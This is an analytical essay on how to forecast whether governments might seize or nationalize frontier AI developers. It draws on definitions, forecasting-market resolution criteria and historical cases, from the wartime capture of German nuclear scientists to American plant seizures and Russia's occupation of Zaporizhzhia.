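# Forecasting state seizure or forcible takeover of frontier AI developers

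## What would count as a state seizing an AI developer?

A state seizes an AI developer when it takes control of the developer's assets, operations or people without free consent. Frontier AI developers are companies or laboratories that train AI models at or near the best current capability. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and most of the leading developers, in China as well as the United States, are private firms. Their models now matter to armies and intelligence services as well as ordinary customers, so governments have a reason to want a say in when developers release models, who may use them and who else gets a copy. Governments usually get this say by buying the product or regulating the seller.

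Anyone estimating the probability of seizure first has to decide which events would count, and everyday language is little help. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) says that readers of an earlier column on nationalizing the AI companies took it for a plea to bail them out, when Ackerman had meant expropriation. The mistake is understandable, because two months earlier *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) had used the same verb for something much closer to a rescue.

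### What there is to take

A developer is a bundle of quite different things, and a state that captures one of them does not automatically get the rest.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the theft. But weights become outdated quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard imagines the Pentagon forcing a developer to hand over a model, and reckons that better closed models would be on the market within a quarter. A copied model also keeps the behaviour it learned in training. In jhallard's scenario, officials next obtain the newest model and find that it refuses requests that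 look like automated killing or domestic surveillance. They need the company to retrain it to remove the refusals.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Nobody can seize a data centre in secret. Soldiers could remove the chips, but the grid connection and cooling plant would stay behind, so a captor normally has to use the site where it stands. Data centres are a familiar kind of property to seize for a government that controls the ground, and jhallard thinks a state could hand a working one over to another lab within weeks, provided the new lab can run it.

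Developers often do not own the data centres they use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, most of Anthropic's compute sits in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic could not stay at the frontier if those companies had to drop it as a customer. A government can therefore deprive a developer of compute by putting pressure on the companies that host it. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists similar methods, including cutting a firm off from state-backed power grids, restricting its supply of semiconductors and requiring it to use government-controlled data centres.

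Staff can refuse to work, or leave. jhallard points out that many of the most important researchers are already rich, and that California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them join a competitor. They can also stay and quietly slow down; in the scenario, the retrained model takes twice the normal time to arrive. Staff also hold the developer's unpublished know-how. Some of it is recorded in code, datasets and records of experiments, which a state can copy much as it copies weights. The rest is judgement about which experiments to trust and what to try next, which a state cannot obtain with a search warrant. As evidence, jhallard cites Meta, which hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on enormous pay packages and, as of early 2026, still had not caught up. One company's poor results prove little, but they do suggest that even willing staff do not bring all of a laboratory's abilities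 with them.

This protection may not last, because developers are trying to automate their own research. jhallard expects a lab that depends on 15 executives to be far easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers.

Finally, a state could take over the legal entity, which holds the contracts, cash, intellectual property and debts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets Anthropic's filing for a share sale in October 2026 as showing that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. A state that took over the company would inherit both the money and the commitments, but it would get neither by taking only the weights.

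### Which state, and by what means

The home state is where the developer is based. It has the courts, police, tax office and immigration service, and can in principle reach everything just described. A host state is one where the developer keeps assets, typically a data centre that stores a copy of some weights. It controls the site but not the headquarters, and few of the researchers live there. A rival state is an adversary of the home state. It has no lawful authority over the developer in the home state, so it would have to rely on spying, recruitment, sabotage or war.

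One country can be all three to different companies. The United States is Anthropic's home state, and it would be a host state to a foreign firm that rented servers in Virginia. Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company is in California, so two governments have home-state powers over parts of it.

The means of coercion run roughly as follows, from mild to severe:

1. Compelled access or a compelled halt: the state orders the developer to let officials use a model or to hand over a copy, or else to stop training or selling one.
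2. Compelled production: the developer has to make something it would not otherwise make, such as a version of its model without the refusals.
3. Installed managers: the state appoints people who run the company or can overrule those who do.
4. Forced transfer of shares: the owners have to give or sell part of the company to the state, or to a buyer the state approves.
5. Full expropriation: the state takes title to the whole company, with or without paying for it.
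6. Detention of staff: the state arrests researchers, confines them to a site or makes them work.
7. Armed occupation: soldiers or police hold the offices and data centres.

Compelled access, halts and production are all forms of legal compulsion, meaning a binding order that makes a company do, supply or stop something while leaving its owners and managers in place. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Defense Secretary threatened Anthropic with such an order in February 2026. The ranking is by severity, and a state may not follow it in order. In a crisis, a host state might well begin by sending armed police to a developer's site, because the site is on its territory but it has no shares to take.

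The free-consent part of the definition is hard to apply because companies sometimes sign contracts under threat. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's report on a forecasting workshop, treats a contract as voluntary even if the government pressured the company to sign. It counts a contract as legally compelled only if officials used a legal instrument to force it on the company. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a company as a willing partner even if it signed because it expected to be ordered to.

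Theft and sabotage are substitutes for seizure. Stealing a model's weights lets a state use the model without controlling the company that made it, while sabotage only weakens a competitor. Both are easier for a rival state than sending troops, so a rival that can steal the weights has less reason to seize the developer. Theft may have the opposite effect on the developer's home state by giving it a new argument for taking over the developer's security.

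### Control and ownership

A state can have ownership or control of an AI developer without having both. Ownership is title to the company and a claim on its profits, while control is the power to decide what the company trains, what it releases and to whom.

A state can own part of an AI developer without controlling it. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies give the US government 5 per cent of their equity. A month earlier, President Trump had sounded open to partial government ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A 5 per cent stake would not give the government control of a company. Even a majority of the ordinary shares might not be enough at Anthropic, where, by Mowshowitz's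 account, a special class of share lets the founders run the company more or less indefinitely.

Control without ownership is the more important case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a US president might gain such control over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The president would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make companies accept government contracts and to direct the supply of computing hardware, until nobody outside the government's project had the chips for a frontier training run. The result could be much the same as a seizure, though no company would have changed hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum of state control, and argues that custody of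 the models and authority over their release matter more than who owns the shares. On this view, China has less need to seize its developers because it can already steer them through licensing, procurement and party channels.

In hard nationalization, the state takes ownership or full operational control of a developer. In soft nationalization, the developer stays privately owned, but the state gains increasing control over it through contracts, orders, rules or minority stakes.

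Cheng and Katzke set out the idea of soft nationalization in 2024, in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would bring frontier AI into a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They expected officials to use one policy lever after another as security concerns grew, and they listed thirteen sets of these levers. The mild ones include reports on large training runs and government liaison officers inside the labs. Stronger ones include official approval before a training run starts, government seats on the board, and a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions. The strongest are majority ownership, as at General Motors in 2009, and outright purchase, as with the railway company Conrail in 1976.

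They saw full nationalization as a last resort. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would hesitate to damage it. Several of the parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each and had tied their AI labs closely into the rest of the business, so a takeover would be ruinously expensive and would end up in court. The government could also probably get what it wanted through the levers without nationalizing. Only this last argument is convincing, because the others rely on the expense and damage a takeover would cause, which have often failed to stop frightened governments.

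A reader made nearly that objection in the comments, arguing that the obstacles are those of a normal technology. A government seriously alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would get around them and end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. Someone on the authors' side replied that Washington mainly wants control over security matters, such as cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and can have that without owning a lab. But they also conceded that officials might need some years to become as worried as AI safety researchers already were, would try the levers short of ownership in the meantime, and would probably decide whether to nationalize fully based on how well those levers worked. Soft control may therefore be a step toward hard nationalization, so a forecaster who sees a lot of it cannot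 take it as evidence that hard nationalization will not follow.

Another reader complained that the term was too broad, since most industries have inspectors and government contracts and nobody calls them nationalized. The authors agreed that the label is a poor fit for many of the individual levers.

### Counting past cases

Forecasters who want more than intuition usually start with a reference class, which is a set of past cases considered similar to the one being forecast, such as all large arms makers in countries at war. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Because the base rate alone doesn't account for timing, forecasters also need the hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

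A hypothetical example shows how a base rate relates to a yearly hazard. Suppose states seize 10 of 50 strategically important firms, each followed for 20 years, giving a base rate of 20 per cent. If the yearly hazard *h* is constant, a firm's chance of being seized at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.2 for 20 years gives a hazard of about 1.1 per cent a year and a five-year forecast of a little over 5 per cent.

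Seizures cluster in wars and emergencies, so the hazard rate is not constant. Case selection is a bigger worry, because a historian who starts from famous seizures will leave out the many comparable firms that were never seized and get far too high a base rate. The count also depends on how the historian defines a seizure.

### One episode under four definitions

Halden is a hypothetical American AI developer. In March the government orders it to hold back a new model and give a copy of the weights to an intelligence agency. Halden complies and continues to train its next model as it chooses. In June, after a large cyberattack, a second order lets officials start or stop any training run and entitles the government to every finished model, to use as it sees fit. In September the government takes 30 per cent of the shares, leaving private investors with the other 70 per cent, and appoints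 a director who can overrule the rest of the board on what to train and release.

Whether the state has taken over Halden depends on the resolution criteria, the rules for resolving a forecasting question as yes or no. Manifold, a website where people bet on such questions, has several versions. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate tests for soft and hard nationalization, and the hard test starts from majority ownership. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* doesn't require ownership, only direct management or the power to override the board on core decisions. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* depends on whether the government has dominant, though not necessarily complete, managerial authority. Anderson-Samways and Delaney define a government-led project as one in which the government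 both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

| Definition, applied to Halden | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership (*Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, hard test) | No | No | No |
| Start/stop authority plus the model (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to override the board (Manifold, on Anthropic) | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
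| Dominant managerial authority (Manifold, on OpenAI) | No | Arguable | Probably |

The March entry for the board test is arguable because a ban on releasing one model overrides the directors on deployment, though only once. Temporary control is also hard to classify. Suppose a court strikes down all three measures in October and Halden's old board gets its powers back. The Anthropic question depends on whether the government takes control before a deadline, so a few weeks of control in September would settle it as a yes, even though private directors would be running the company again by the end of the year.

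## How have states captured the scientific programmes of other countries?

Most of the well-known cases date from the 1940s, when the victors of the Second World War competed for German science. An army had usually defeated the enemy before anyone seized the laboratories, so these cases are little help in estimating how often states attack foreign research programmes. They are more useful for judging what a state gets from a programme it has captured.

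### Alsos and Farm Hall

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, owed much of its urgency to the fear that Germany would build one first. Its head, General Leslie Groves, sent an intelligence unit code-named Alsos through Italy, France and Germany with the advancing Allied armies to find out how close the Germans were.

Colonel Boris Pash, who planned the unit's operations, later counted nine missions under enemy fire, four of them ahead of the forward combat troops. His soldiers knew no details of the Manhattan Project, so they could not reveal any if the Germans captured them. The scientists followed once an area was reasonably safe. The unit also seized an ally's property, taking more than 80 tons of critical material from a French government arsenal, according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

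Some of the best targets in Germany lay in areas that other powers were due to occupy. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an intelligence history that the CIA released in 1994, describes American and British forces seizing scientists and materials from the agreed French and Soviet zones before their allies arrived. The Alsos mission found the remaining German stockpile of uranium ore near Stassfurt, in the future Soviet zone, and, according to Big Think, took two weeks to truck it out.

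On 23 April 1945 Pash's men reached Haigerloch, in southern Germany. They found an experimental reactor in a cave below the castle, with uranium and heavy water buried nearby. (Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons, which helps sustain a chain reaction.) They dismantled the reactor and shipped everything to the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, calls the reactor a failed experiment. Lowenhaupt thinks the Germans had almost achieved a self-sustaining reaction, which is consistent with NIST's description but suggests that the material was more worth capturing.

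The British then interned ten leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, an English country house, and hid microphones in the rooms. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes a conversation from 4 August 1945, two days before Hiroshima, in which Walter Gerlach recalled telling a British officer that the Germans had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium. The interned physicists were amazed when they heard about the bomb.

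By then the Allies had little physics left to learn from these men. The Americans had tested a bomb in July, less than three months after the raid on Haigerloch. The Allies held the physicists at Farm Hall to keep them away from the Soviets. Lowenhaupt says that the Allies released them only after Hiroshima, under conditions meant to ensure that they would not want to go to the Soviet Union.

### Uranium and physicists for Moscow

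The Soviet search began on 23 March 1945, when Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD secret police, proposed to Stalin that special teams search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) uses Soviet records and the Germans' memoirs to reconstruct what followed. Beria put his deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin in charge. Military counter-intelligence ran the operations, and physicists from Moscow's only atomic laboratory, some of them dressed as NKVD colonels, gave scientific advice. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went to Germany. Since the laboratory employed fewer than 100 people, work in Moscow must have almost stopped for about two months.

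The main Soviet group reached Berlin on 3 May. Most of the equipment at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics had already been moved south, but the deputy director had never received his instructions to destroy the archive, and the team found a full description of the German uranium project. Soviet physicists were already ahead of the Germans in some areas, but the team still stripped the building. When Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, visited in late July, even the switches and wiring were gone.

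The physicist Manfred von Ardenne, who ran his own laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, supposedly to sign an agreement on a new institute. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, nearly 100 soldiers arrived at the laboratory and told everybody to pack. The contents filled about 750 boxes.

Nikolaus Riehl, chief scientist of the uranium producer Auer, had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that the British or Americans would arrive before the Soviets. Two Soviet physicists found him and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, but he did not return for ten years.

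The Soviet Union had more trouble finding uranium in Germany than finding physicists. In May 1945 the Moscow laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Two of its scientists who were visiting Germany, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for more. At a former paint factory in Berlin, they found records of a shipment of several hundred tons by a firm called Rohes. Counter-intelligence officers arrested one of the firm's managers and interrogated him overnight, and he named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns with that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine before they found the uranium at a leather tannery in the tenth. More than 100 tons of oxide went to Moscow.

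Another team found nearly 100 tons of uranium at Auer's factory in Oranienburg. American aircraft had bombed the factory heavily, wrecking the plant, but much of the uranium remained. Lowenhaupt lists the raid among the measures to keep German nuclear capability from spreading.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic bomb project, estimated that the Soviets had seized a total of 300 tons of German uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. If most of this was oxide, it contained roughly 250 tons of uranium. That would have been enough for both the first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946 and needed 46 tons, and the first one to make plutonium for bombs, which started up in June 1948 and needed 150.

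The captured scientists had little to do until Hiroshima, after which Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. Beria told von Ardenne to build it. Von Ardenne reasoned that he would never see Germany again if he did, so he offered to work on enriching uranium instead (raising the share of the form that sustains a chain reaction). Beria's committee agreed after discussing it for half an hour, so even a captive could bargain a little if his captors needed his knowledge.

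### Paperclip and Osoaviakhim

Operation Paperclip brought German scientists and engineers to the United States, most famously the rocket engineers around Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile. Mick writes in *Serving Two Dictators* that the Western Allies took home only a few hundred specialists and relied more on German documents. The often-quoted figure of about 1,600 people for Paperclip includes arrivals well into the 1950s.

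Most of Paperclip falls outside the definition of seizure because the recruits had contracts. But they signed in a hungry, occupied country, and Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim* notes that the Western powers sometimes pressured specialists by detaining them first. The terms could also be poor. Oleynikov quotes a wife who scolded her husband for agreeing to work in America for $6 a day. She thought they would live better even in Russia.

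The Soviet Union first employed German specialists in Germany, in special design offices in its occupation zone, then decided to move them. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* cites a decree of 17 April 1946 that ordered the aviation ministry to deport 1,400 German engineers and workers, or 3,500 people including their families. Preparations for Operation Osoaviakhim, which also covered other industries, took another six months.

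The Soviet operation began before dawn on 22 October 1946, though some accounts give the day before or after. Soldiers surrounded houses chosen in advance, told the families to pack and took them to waiting trains. The CIA's *Soviet Deportation of Junkers' Employees* reports that at about 4 a.m. armed Russians entered the homes of some 700 employees of the Junkers aircraft works in Dessau. Other troops took over the telephone and telegraph offices so that nobody could warn the rest, and closed the railways to ordinary passengers. Each family got one truck for its furniture.

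Mick counts some 2,300 specialists, plus their families, taken that night, out of around 3,000 specialists whom the Soviet Union took between 1945 and 1947. Sandboxx's *The Soviet version of Operation Paperclip was way bigger (but less successful)*, a popular account, estimates 6,500 people altogether. That is about right, since the April decree's ratio of two and a half people per specialist would give 5,750.

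The deportation damaged the rocket programme it was meant to secure. In 1946, while Helmut Gröttrup's rocket team was still in Germany working for the Soviet Union, it had better working conditions than von Braun's team in America, and Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did. The Soviet government was already spending heavily on rockets, while the American government had no programme for developing new ones. After the move, Gröttrup's team lived on an island in Lake Seliger and helped to reconstruct the V-2. It could propose new designs, but Soviet engineers did the building.

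The Germans at first thought that finishing the work quickly would get them home, but they were given new targets. By 1947 and 1948 some of the rocket engineers were deliberately holding back, and after 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities. Many had concluded that good ideas lengthened their stay. At one institute, 13 specialists whose contracts had run out stayed away from work for a week in 1949 and came back when the ministry extended the contracts by a year.

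Two men who led half-day strikes got 25 years in prison, but the police arrested only a few dozen Germans in all. The police usually punished outspoken critics by sending them home up to two years later than the others.

Consent alone may not explain the difference between the two rocket teams. Von Braun's group stayed together and prospered, and in 1958 its rocket put the first American satellite into orbit. The Soviet authorities kept their Germans out of the main programme, which would have limited what even volunteers could achieve. Riehl had no real choice about going, but he delivered what his captors most wanted within about a year.

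### Two cases of denial

In February 1940 Germany and France both wanted the heavy water held by Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company. The French armaments minister, Raoul Dautry, sent a banker, Jacques Allier, to buy it. BNP Paribas' *Jacques Allier, banker in the ‘secret war’* reports that Norsk Hydro's general manager, Axel Aubert, sympathised with France and accepted at once. The factory manager drove the whole available stock, 185 kg, down icy mountain roads to Oslo by night, and Allier's party flew it to Britain. BNP Paribas' *The Perilous Mission of a Paris Banker during the ‘Phoney War’* dates the heavy water's arrival in Paris to between 16 and 18 March.

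Germany invaded Norway three weeks later and captured the factory, so France had kept the existing heavy water from Germany, but not the means of making more. Germany then invaded France. According to files in Britain's National Archives, the cylinders were moved to a bank vault in Clermont-Ferrand and then to a prison cell in Riom. To retrieve them, Allier threatened the warden with a revolver and had prisoners carry them to his car. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to leave France, but his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski sailed from Bordeaux with the heavy water on 19 June, aboard the SS Broompark. By December they were continuing their research in Cambridge.

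This evacuation worked because the asset was small, its owner was willing, and two people who knew how to use it went with it. It also needed a friendly country to receive the asset both times it was moved.

At the end of the Second World War, Japan had cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear research. In October 1945 the American occupiers gave the physicist Yoshio Nishina permission to use his for biology and medicine. A month later, according to the Nuclear Museum, the US Secretary of War ordered the destruction of every cyclotron in Japan, and troops broke them up.

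The order seems to have been a mistake. Groves had asked for someone to "secure" the machines, and a member of his staff apparently took this to mean destroying them. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) reported that General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo blamed a higher authority. When Australia complained, *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)* gave Acheson's reply that the State Department agreed scientific equipment in Japan should be preserved. Scientists at Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site, called the destruction "wanton and stupid", according to Time. The occupiers had complete control of the territory, but they destroyed valuable research equipment that part of their own government wanted to keep.

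### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion of Ukraine began. Its capture is the best recent example of an army taking a complex technical site by force and then needing the staff to run it, although the plant is a power station and not a research programme.

The Ukrainian staff kept running the plant under armed guard. That autumn Russian forces detained its director, Ihor Murashov, for several days, and Russia declared the plant Russian state property and set up a subsidiary of Rosatom, its state nuclear company, to operate it. The new management pressed workers to sign contracts with it, and in February 2024 it barred those still employed by the Ukrainian operator from entering the site.

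The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has produced no electricity since September 2022, but it still needs electricity to cool its fuel, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). When the outside supply failed again in November 2026, the plant relied on its emergency generators for the 28th time in the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency was trying to arrange a ninth local truce so engineers could repair the power line.

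The plant's workers are also in danger. The Russian state outlet Vesti reported the plant's own count of 12 employees killed between April and late October 2026. A later Vesti report, *Гросси призвал немедленно прекратить атаки на сотрудников ЗАЭС* (Мамаев, 2026), describes a drone killing an electrician on his way to a shift. Vesti blames Ukraine for the attacks, but each government routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant.

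Russia deprived Ukraine of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. Russia has held the reactors for more than four years but has not been able to use them, because they stand on the front line and depend on grid power that the war keeps interrupting. An army that seized a data centre would have the same trouble getting reliable power.

### What the captors gained

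| Case | Did the captor already hold the territory? | Main prize | Warning | Gain, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsos, 1944–45 | Partly; some raids ran ahead of the front | Documents and uranium; physicists, mainly to keep them from others | Months | Knowledge within months that Germany had no bomb; no visible speed-up of the American one |
| Paperclip, from 1945 | Yes | People | Recruits had contracts | Large, but over a decade or more |
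| Soviet uranium search, 1945 | Yes | Uranium | Months | Large; reactor fuel by late 1946 |
| Soviet capture of nuclear scientists, 1945 | Yes | People and their laboratories | Days at most | Uranium metal in 1946; help with enrichment from about 1948 |
| Osoaviakhim, 1946 | Yes, for over a year | People | None | Moderate for a few years, then falling |
| Heavy water, 1940 | No; France bought it before the invasion | Material | Months | Research under way again in Britain by December 1940 |
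| Japanese cyclotrons, 1945 | Yes | None; the aim was destruction | None | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | No; troops took it by assault | The site | About a week | No electricity since September 2022; an immediate loss to Ukraine |

The large gains in the table all went to states that held the territory securely and could move what they took to a safe place at home. Advance warning helped the losing side less than one might expect. For example, the Germans had months to hide their uranium but lost most of it because nobody moved it out of the country.

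### People or equipment?

Oleynikov argues that German uranium may have mattered more to the Soviet atomic bomb than any of the scientists who came with it. The bomb is the best test of the common view that scientists were the Allies' most valuable gain from Germany, because historians have debated the German contribution for decades. Soviet officials played down that contribution on the grounds that they had used only a few German scientists, most of them second-rate, but Oleynikov responds that this overlooks the uranium.

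The evidence on materials is strong. Besides the uranium, nearly all the project's electronic components came from Germany for almost five years after the war. The control board at the Soviet test site contained 200 relays from a V-2 factory. Before the captured equipment arrived, laboratories had been lending each other a single meter for a day or two at a time.

Seizing equipment was still wasteful. Much of von Ardenne's and Gustav Hertz's apparatus went to an institute in Kharkov instead of to the Black Sea, where its owners were, and Riehl's vacuum oven went to Siberia by mistake. Hertz, a Nobel laureate, warned that if he had to use the equipment of 1900, he would produce the physics of 1900.

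Riehl's work is the main evidence that the German scientists helped the Soviet programme. A reactor needs very pure uranium metal, and in 1945 the Soviet Union had hardly any experience of making it. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimated that his group had probably brought metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Riehl received a Stalin Prize and the title of Hero of Socialist Labour. But his group took a faster purification method from the official American history of the bomb project, which anyone could buy, and made another important change at the suggestion of a Soviet scientist.

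The other groups contributed less to the first bomb, which used plutonium, because many of them were working on enriched uranium. Their filters improved the later enrichment plants, and in 1948 Hertz and two colleagues helped fix the first of these plants when it was producing nothing. Some German projects failed. A heavy-water plant at Norilsk, for example, filled with foam when it started up in 1952, never worked reliably and closed ten years later.

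The first Soviet bomb followed American plans that Soviet spies had obtained, so its design did not come from the German scientists or materials. The CIA doubted that the Germans had contributed directly to weapons, partly because the Soviet authorities had isolated them. Soviet teams worked on the same problems in parallel and received the Germans' results, but seldom shared their own.

Estimates of the time saved differ widely. Khariton recalled Kurchatov's view that the German uranium had saved a year, while Oleynikov concludes that German resources as a whole saved up to five. He thinks that without them the Soviet Union would probably have succeeded within the ten years that American intelligence had predicted, and his five-year figure makes most sense against that prediction. But the American analysts knew little about the Soviet project and the 1949 test surprised them, so their forecast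 is a poor guide to how long the project would have taken without German resources. A saving of one to two years seems more likely, since Kurchatov knew what his reactors lacked. Adding the CIA's 6 to 12 months to Kurchatov's year would be wrong, because the uranium and the skill to refine it were needed for the same reactors.

Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) credit the Soviet bomb to Soviet physics, captive Germans, espionage, and the resources of the arms industry and the Gulag together, without ranking them. That is sensible as history, but we can still judge whether captured specialists were decisive, because what a captor gains depends on what it lacked. They probably were not decisive for the Soviet bomb, since the Soviet Union had good physicists and was short of uranium. They probably were for American rocketry, since the United States in 1945 had plenty of money and industry but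 nobody who had built a large rocket.

Captured scientists can also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet authorities had picked out of a prisoner-of-war camp, led the experiments on a light, fast centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Soviet Union held such specialists for a cooling-off period before letting them go home, around two years in his case. After his return, Zippe patented a centrifuge, and the work later shaped enrichment plants in Europe and Japan and helped the programmes of Pakistan and Iraq.

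### The cases nobody counts

These episodes make the average capture look more rewarding than it was. They are famous partly because they produced results, and search teams that found empty laboratories left fewer memoirs than the one that found 100 tons of uranium in a tannery. Historians also know more about captures by the winners of the war, who kept what they captured and often their files.

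Secrecy has less predictable effects. Khariton and Kikoin's search became public only in 1996, at a conference on the history of the Soviet project. Beria ordered German equipment moved to a Soviet laboratory in May 1945, and Rosatom declassified the order more than 70 years later, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025). The copy of the CIA's assessment released in 2017 lacks three pages. Captures that both sides had reason to hide may still be unknown.

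The Germans rarely learned what became of their results, while Soviet scientists had political reasons to deny foreign help, especially after the campaign against Western influence in the late 1940s. Outsiders had even less information. Lowenhaupt describes how British analysts in 1951 worked out roughly where one group of captive biophysicists was living by comparing the weather mentioned in the group's letters home with Soviet weather charts. Censors had removed nearly everything else from the letters.

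## How have states taken over firms and scientists at home?

A government can take over a firm on its own territory without first defeating an army. American presidents took over companies dozens of times between 1917 and 1952, usually by signing an order and sending a few officials to the head office. The Soviet government already owned its factories, so its takeovers consisted of arresting engineers.

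### Railways, telephones and radio

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its railways were congested, short of money and close to a strike. That December, President Wilson took control of nearly all of them, which made up about a twelfth of the American economy. The owners did not sue, though many people had expected them to. Hanna, in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, attributes this partly to the terms. The government promised payments based on average operating income over the three profitable years to June 1917. The companies kept title to the tracks and trains, while the government raised wages, made overdue repairs and ran the network as one system until March 1920.

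The telephone and telegraph companies were even more willing to be taken over. Western Union's president told the Senate that nationalization would be better than a union, and the companies expected a windfall for their shareholders. In July 1918 the Post Office took over both industries by making the companies sign contracts that gave it control of their operations and revenue. It changed little at first, but it held down wages, the workers went on strike and service was poor. The government had a bill ready to keep the networks permanently, but dropped it and returned them in 1919.

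Radio was the newest of these technologies, and the Navy wanted to keep control of it. The Navy took over about 50 commercial stations at the start of the war and closed all the others, including amateur stations. In 1918 it bought patents and installations from two large companies, one of them American Marconi, which had a British parent. Congress twice refused to make the Navy's monopoly permanent, partly because the Army and other departments wanted radio too. The Navy still refused to return the industry to owners with foreign connections, and instead handed it to the Radio Corporation of America, a new American company with close ties to General Electric.

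The War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in September 1918 because the company refused to obey a National War Labor Board order to rehire workers it had fired for joining a union. The department ran the factory through a government-owned corporation until early 1919. An agreement limited Smith & Wesson's profit to $1, and the company later received 30 per cent of the compensation it claimed.

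The U.S. government has also taken property from owners who had done nothing to provoke it. In 1917 and 1918, the War Department requisitioned a carpet mill in Massachusetts and a tea company's premises in New Jersey because cartridge makers needed the space. Both are in a list of earlier presidential seizures that Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case that struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

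### What the German patents were worth

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the US government seize German-owned property in America. Acting as a host state, it took the American subsidiaries of the drug makers Merck and Bayer and later sold them. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* reports that the government also confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms. The licences were nonexclusive, so competitors could use the same invention.

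Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to measure what a country gains by taking foreign technology. They compared fields of chemistry in which American firms had received licences to German patents with fields in which they had not, before and after the confiscation, a method called difference-in-differences. Using data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, they estimated that licensing increased American invention by 20 per cent. To illustrate the method, if American inventors' patents rose from 100 to 150 a year in the licensed fields and from 100 to 125 in the others, the growth of the chemical industry would explain the rise to 125. Licensing would explain the further rise to 150, which is a 20 per cent increase over 125.

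The method assumes that the two groups of fields would have grown at the same rate without the licences. This may not hold, because American firms chose which patents to license and may have picked fields that were about to grow quickly. Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied the same episode from the German side and found evidence of the opposite bias, with wartime needs steering licensing towards weaker fields. They also found that licensing was associated with 28 per cent more invention in Germany, so confiscation does not seem to have discouraged the people who lost their patents.

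Patents give a legal right and a written description, but they leave out some of the knowledge needed to run a dye works. DuPont, the American chemical company, had to recruit chemists from Bayer after the war to learn it. The American gain also depended on giving many firms access to the technology, so a government that seized model weights and kept them in one secret laboratory should not expect a similar benefit.

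### Plant seizures in the Second World War

In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt sent the Army into North American Aviation, a Californian maker of military aircraft, after a strike stopped production. Frankfurter's list has 51 seizures in labour disputes between then and the Japanese surrender in August 1945, and eight for other reasons. A single entry can cover one Cleveland electricity company, which the government held for two days, or some 3,300 coal mines.

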